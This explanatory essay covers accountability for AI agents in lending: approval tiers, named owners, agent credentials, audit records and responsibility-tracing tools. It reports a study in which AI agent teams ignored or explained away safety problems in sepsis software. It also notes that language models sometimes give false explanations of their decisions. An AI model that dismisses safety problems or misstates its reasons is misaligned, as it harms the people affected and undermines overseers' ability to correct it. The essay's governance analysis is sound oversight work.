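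Some legal duties apply even if no victim has proved harm. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets applicants, including businesses, obtain specific reasons for a refusal. Suppose an AI agent refused a business a loan because of a mistaken report that it was insolvent. If the lender cited the report, the owner would spot the mistake immediately. If the agent's explanation left the report out, the owner wouldn't learn of the mistake, and the lender might not know it had given a false reason.

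Courts and regulators can also hold missing records against a company. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep data on how its hiring affects different groups, a plaintiff or an agency may infer that the effect was discriminatory. An employer that expects this has reason to keep the data, even if it might help someone sue it.

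## Ways of keeping a decision traceable to a responsible person

A company that expects a customer or a court to ask who was responsible for a decision has to prepare the answer before its agent acts. Two documents from 2026 give official guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), from Singapore's government agency the Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses companies that deploy agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight, but acknowledge that the evidence for them varies considerably.

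### Sorting decisions by the cost of a mistake

IMDA advises companies to consider what an agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how autonomously it works. It then recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before a high-stakes or irreversible action. Bengio and colleagues note that the framework also lists unusual behaviour by the agent and limits set by the user as reasons to involve a person.

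A lender could list everything its agent does and ask, for each item, how much a mistake would cost the applicant and whether the lender could undo it. The answers might produce three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may act | Reading accounts; asking for a missing bank statement; approving a small loan within policy | Mistakes cost the applicant little, or the lender can easily correct them |
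| A person must approve | Refusing a loan; contacting a firm's suppliers | A mistake could seriously harm the firm |
| A person must decide | Demanding early repayment of a loan; changing the credit policy | A mistake could close a firm or affect every applicant |

A lender that counted only its own losses would probably put refusals in the top row.

Someone also has to assign each case to a tier, and an agent that does this can hide its own mistakes from officers. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model that judges ambiguous cases. In its example, an agent has to ask for approval once it has drafted an email to a customer, and the log shows that a language model decided whether the agent had reached that point. That is much easier to judge than whether a refusal could ruin a firm. It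 would be safer to use fixed rules based on facts that the agent doesn't produce, such as the size of the loan. A model could then add cases to the approval list but never remove them.

The lender can also make a decision easier to reverse. Before refusing a loan, the agent could send the firm its provisional reasons and wait two days for corrections. The firm that the agent confused with an insolvent company would probably have spotted the mistake. Only firms about to be refused would have to wait, although some of them would rather know at once so they could apply elsewhere.

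Both Cheng and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but a low default rate doesn't show that an agent's refusals are reliable. Before moving refusals to a lower tier, the lender would need to have officers reassess a random sample of them. Cheng and colleagues present their email agent only as an illustration, so it doesn't show that gradual relaxation works.

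### An owner with the power to stop the system

In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, Sharma argues that when an agent acts, "a named executive must own the consequence". Sharma recommends a drill in which managers defend one of the agent's high-stakes decisions as if under legal scrutiny. If they can't trace the decision to the company's objectives and to what people intended, the agent shouldn't be running. This resembles Shabad's three-year test, but a company can run the drill before anything goes wrong. Somebody other than the managers should choose the decision, because the managers would be tempted to pick one that is easy to defend.

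The owner needs enough power to act on the drill's results. At the lender, the owner would need to be able to change the agent's instructions, take away its browser, reopen a refusal and stop the agent altogether. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM proposal for responding in stages. The operator first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. The milder steps are useful because an owner whose only option is to halt all lending will hesitate to use it.

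The September 2026 panel article by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG advised companies to name a person for every decision and also to govern the whole system. These recommendations are in tension. If each decision has a separate owner, nobody may be looking at the combined effect, but one owner of the whole system can't know the details of thousands of refusals. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every component of an agent passes its own safety review but the combination breaks regulations. Sharma gives the example of a purchasing agent that repeatedly succeeds in negotiating prices until a critical supplier collapses.

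Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a similar problem in teams made up entirely of AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the agents had to choose between these requirements because no software could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even software that treated every patient with sepsis and no one else would have cost about $1,445 per patient.

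When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points on Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found.

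The only reliable remedy was to have the manager agent write a document specifying what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. Together, these changes brought teams back to the single agent's level of safety on every model. A safety lead without the document worked on three models but less consistently on the other two, and the document alone helped only modestly and inconsistently. A group chat, several kinds of review, and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help.

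This experiment used the single agent's choice as its target, which isn't necessarily the choice a hospital should make. The safety lead was also software, so appointing it made no person answerable. Still, the result suggests that making everyone responsible for the whole is not enough, and that someone needs a clear statement of the overall goal and the authority to enforce it.

A lender could follow this by putting one person in charge of the whole lending system and naming others for particular kinds of decision. Every refusal could then be traced to someone who can reopen the case and someone who can change the system. This seems the best way to reconcile the panel's two recommendations, because a named person would be responsible for every decision, even when no person made it. The arrangement is more complicated when outside suppliers are involved. According to Mondaq, a legal news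 site, Singapore's framework recommends contracts that divide responsibility for security, performance and data protection between a company and its suppliers.

A named owner can also become a scapegoat. An executive could give the title to a junior manager with no budget, then blame that manager for whatever goes wrong. To make this harder, the lender should write down the owner's powers at the start and record each request the owner makes for more staff, further tests or a pause, and who turned it down. If a director had refused the owner's request to remove the agent's browser, the record would identify the director.

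### Credentials that show whom an agent acts for

An agent that logs in as the employee who created it makes it hard for other systems to tell whether the employee or the agent acted. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed giving agents credentials of their own. The method extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". At the lender, it might work like this:

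1. A manager logs in and describes in plain language what the agent may do.
2. Software turns the description into access rules that other systems can enforce.
3. The agent receives a signed digital token that identifies the agent, the manager and the permitted actions.
4. When the agent tries to order a credit report or send a letter, the receiving system checks the token before it complies.

Bengio and colleagues add that credentials should expire and that an agent shouldn't be able to transfer them. They say the proposal shows that such credentials are feasible with existing web standards, but it doesn't show that they help people find out who was responsible.

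Credentials of this kind could prevent the problem with medical records that one of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees described. If a shared agent had to carry the permissions of whoever was using it, it couldn't open records that person wasn't allowed to see.

However, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that South's tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards. A token that allowed the lending agent to search the web would show that the search was permitted, but not that the agent had confused two companies. The trail can also lead to software instead of a person. According to Mondaq, Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent an identity tied to a supervising agent or a user. If the supervisor is another agent, an investigator has to follow the chain further to reach a person.

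### Measuring whether a record leads back to someone

Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable without adequate records. An auditor must be able to tell what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence.

Two proposed measures address the question of who was responsible. Both start with the program that carried out an action and trace the chain of responsibility back to whoever initiated it. For a refusal letter, the chain might run from the mailing program to the agent to the manager. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record preserves the whole chain. Chain depth is the average number of links an auditor can follow before reaching a gap.

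Suppose the lending agent takes four relevant actions: it orders a credit report, searches the web, refuses the loan and sends the letter. Each action has a chain of three links. The record preserves all three links for every action except the web search, for which it lists only the search program. Attribution completeness is then 3/4, or 75%, and chain depth is (3 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4, or 2.5. But the search caused the mistaken refusal, so a record that scores 75% may be missing the link that matters most. The lender would learn more by calculating the scores separately for the agent's most consequential actions.

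Nian and colleagues define these measures but do not apply them to a real system. They do report tests of a tool, built by members of the same group, that checks and records each action before an agent carries it out. It blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged about 6 of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak objection to keeping records. The tool recorded which agent had acted, but not the full chain back to a person.

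Leaving one detail out of a record can make it impossible to check whether an agent followed a rule. For example, the lender might forbid its agent to rely on a news report unless the company number in the report matches the applicant's. If the record omits the report's company number, nobody can later tell whether the agent obeyed.

People may also change records after a dispute begins. To guard against this, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, which will no longer match if that entry is changed. A digital signature also lets outsiders check the record without relying on the lender. These methods could stop a director from quietly deleting the owner's warning about the browser, but they can't stop someone from recording something false.

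### Calculating who contributed to a harm

Hu and colleagues want records that can be used to calculate responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party had not made its decisions. Suppose the lender reruns the firm's application many times, and the agent refuses it in 60% of runs when it has a browser and 10% when it doesn't. The causal contribution of the manager who enabled the browser is then 0.5.

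This contribution counts towards responsibility only if a reasonably informed person in the manager's job should have foreseen the harm, which gives a named owner some protection against becoming a scapegoat. The formula is less fair to institutions. The shares must add up to 1, and institutions are assigned whatever remains. Hu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that institutions could have closed the gap and failed to, but the formula assigns them the remainder even when they did everything they reasonably could.

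Their experiments tested only whether software could predict from the early part of an agent's work that the agent would fail. On four sets of tasks, trained monitors did better than chance and better than a language model without special training. In web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was a poorly aimed search, which the monitor associated with a 51% risk of failure. A lender could use such a warning to pause its agent before the agent refused a loan. But the monitor didn't determine who was responsible. In their example, the researchers themselves linked each warning sign to a developer or platform operator.

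Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a system that does assign responsibility. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on.
2. After a harm, the system sets aside messages whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It reruns events without the remaining messages to see which ones made a difference, then grades them. If two messages were each sufficient to cause the harm, each gets a grade of one half.
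4. It compares each participant's conduct with a list of duties that people drew up beforehand. It finds a participant culpable only if that participant broke a duty and contributed to the harm.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents that solved school mathematics problems, with faults deliberately added. They measured error as the total distance between each method's responsibility scores and the correct ones. The version of Audita designed for practical use had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to find the agent at fault. In 138 of 145 failures, an agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with one that should have caught it when combining the answers, so naming only one agent would have left the other out.

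In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never assigned blame, but language models did every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". A lender that asked a chatbot to investigate a bad loan refusal might therefore blame someone who was not at fault.

The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen defined the correct scores using the same theory of causation and the same kind of duties that Audita applies. When they changed the list of duties but not the facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. If the lender had never required anyone to check company numbers, Audita might find nobody culpable for the mix-up, even though the missing rule was the real failing. A company could protect itself by writing very few duties, so someone outside the lending team should approve the list.

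Audita can also identify a software agent as culpable, in which case the lender would still have to say which person answers for that agent. Exact reruns are possible only if the lender can keep the model unchanged. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the lender can get only statistical estimates. Du and Chen offer Audita's findings as evidence for people to weigh in making the legal judgement themselves.

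### A record of the refused loan

A log may contain enough to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the lender made it properly. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a six-part record to fix this. The table below applies the six parts to the loan that the agent refused after confusing two companies, and adds rows for the agent's authority and its owner. The details are invented.

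| Part of the record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Firm's accounts, bank statements and credit report; saved copy of a news report; company number 4471 in the report, 4417 on the application | What information did the agent use, and was it about the right firm? |
| Logic | Versions of the model and instructions; stated reason "applicant is insolvent", based on the news report | Why did the agent say it refused? |
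| Links to other systems | Search tool from an outside supplier; credit report from an agency | Which other companies were involved? |
| Signs of quality | Credit report showed no insolvency; agent did not compare company numbers | Was there a warning that the decision was wrong? |
| Human review | None; the lender required review only for loans above $100,000 | Could anyone have stopped it? |
| Time and integrity | Refused at 10:42 on 3 November 2026; letter sent at 10:43; signed entry linked to the previous one | When did it happen, and has anyone changed the record? |
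| Authority | Token from R. Adeyemi, head of small-business lending; allowed web searches and refusals up to $100,000; valid until 31 December | Who authorised the agent, and to do what? |
| Owner | R. Adeyemi; can reopen the case, change the instructions and stop the agent | Who can explain the decision and put it right? |

With this record, an employee who took the owner's call could find the mistake in minutes and pass it to someone with the power to correct it. The lender could also search for other refusals where the numbers didn't match.

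The record can't show that the stated reason was the real one, because language models sometimes give false explanations. An investigator could use it to trace the refusal to Adeyemi, but to judge fairly whether Adeyemi was to blame, they would also need to find out whether Adeyemi knew that the agent could confuse similar companies, what tests the lender had run, and who chose the $100,000 limit. The lender therefore also needs a record of the decision to deploy the agent, including the test results and any objections.

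Detailed records cost money to store and contain private information. Solozobov suggests keeping brief records of some decisions and full records of others, so the lender could keep full records only for refusals. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and encryption, but admit that they haven't worked out how to reconcile thorough records with laws that limit how much personal data a company keeps. Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that records slow adoption by arguing that distrust slows it more. That may be true of the industry, but it doesn't show that every record is worth its cost to a particular lender.

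Agents may also be harder to document than simpler software. Solozobov concludes that a system of fixed rules can fill five of the six parts, but agents that divide a decision among themselves can't adequately fill any of them unless the format is extended. He bases this on an analysis of how such systems work and hasn't tested it on working agents.

A lender could also keep complete records that nobody reads. Bengio and colleagues recommend alerts for unusual behaviour, and the lender could require staff to read the full record whenever a customer complains. It could also send each refused firm a summary giving the main reason for the refusal and the source of that reason. The firm has the strongest motive to read it. Customers who had their own copy of the evidence, such as Moffatt and Lemkin, found it easier to get an answer.

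### Giving reviewers a better chance

A record of an officer's approval means little if the officer had no realistic chance of noticing a mistake. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight to check that it still works. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for weak review from earlier research, but they don't test them together.

One way is to ask people for fewer approvals and give them more information with each. Suppose the lender handles 1,000 applications a month and its agent takes 50 actions on each. Approving every action, at 30 seconds each, would take about 417 hours a month. If 400 applications end in refusal and an officer instead reviews only those, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours. The officer would also see the finished case with its evidence, instead of a series of separate requests. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, such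 as whether company numbers match.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's. This reduces anchoring and leaves evidence of what the reviewer thought. It takes longer, and early research suggests that people may dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too heavily on AI.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. The lender could occasionally put another company's credit report in a file, count how often officers notice, and block the letter if they miss it. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors might also keep officers alert when real ones are rare. But an officer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%. Because samples this small are imprecise,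 the lender should combine results across officers before drawing conclusions about the review process.

Rotation addresses both fatigue and loss of skill. Officers could spend some days reviewing the agent's work and others assessing applications without AI.

The lender should also separate reviewers from anyone who gains when they approve. An officer who earns a bonus for closing files quickly has a reason to accept every refusal the agent makes. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and reward careful review. These changes could also help officers who fear punishment for overruling the agent, provided the lender doesn't penalise them for reasonable objections that turn out to be wrong.

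Several of these remedies involve watching staff closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more evidence. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Measurement can also distort behaviour, since an officer who has to spend ten minutes on a file can leave it open and do something else. The lender could limit the harm by reporting only team results and using individual results only to offer rest or training. Officers would have more reason to trust these limits if the lender wrote them into their contracts.
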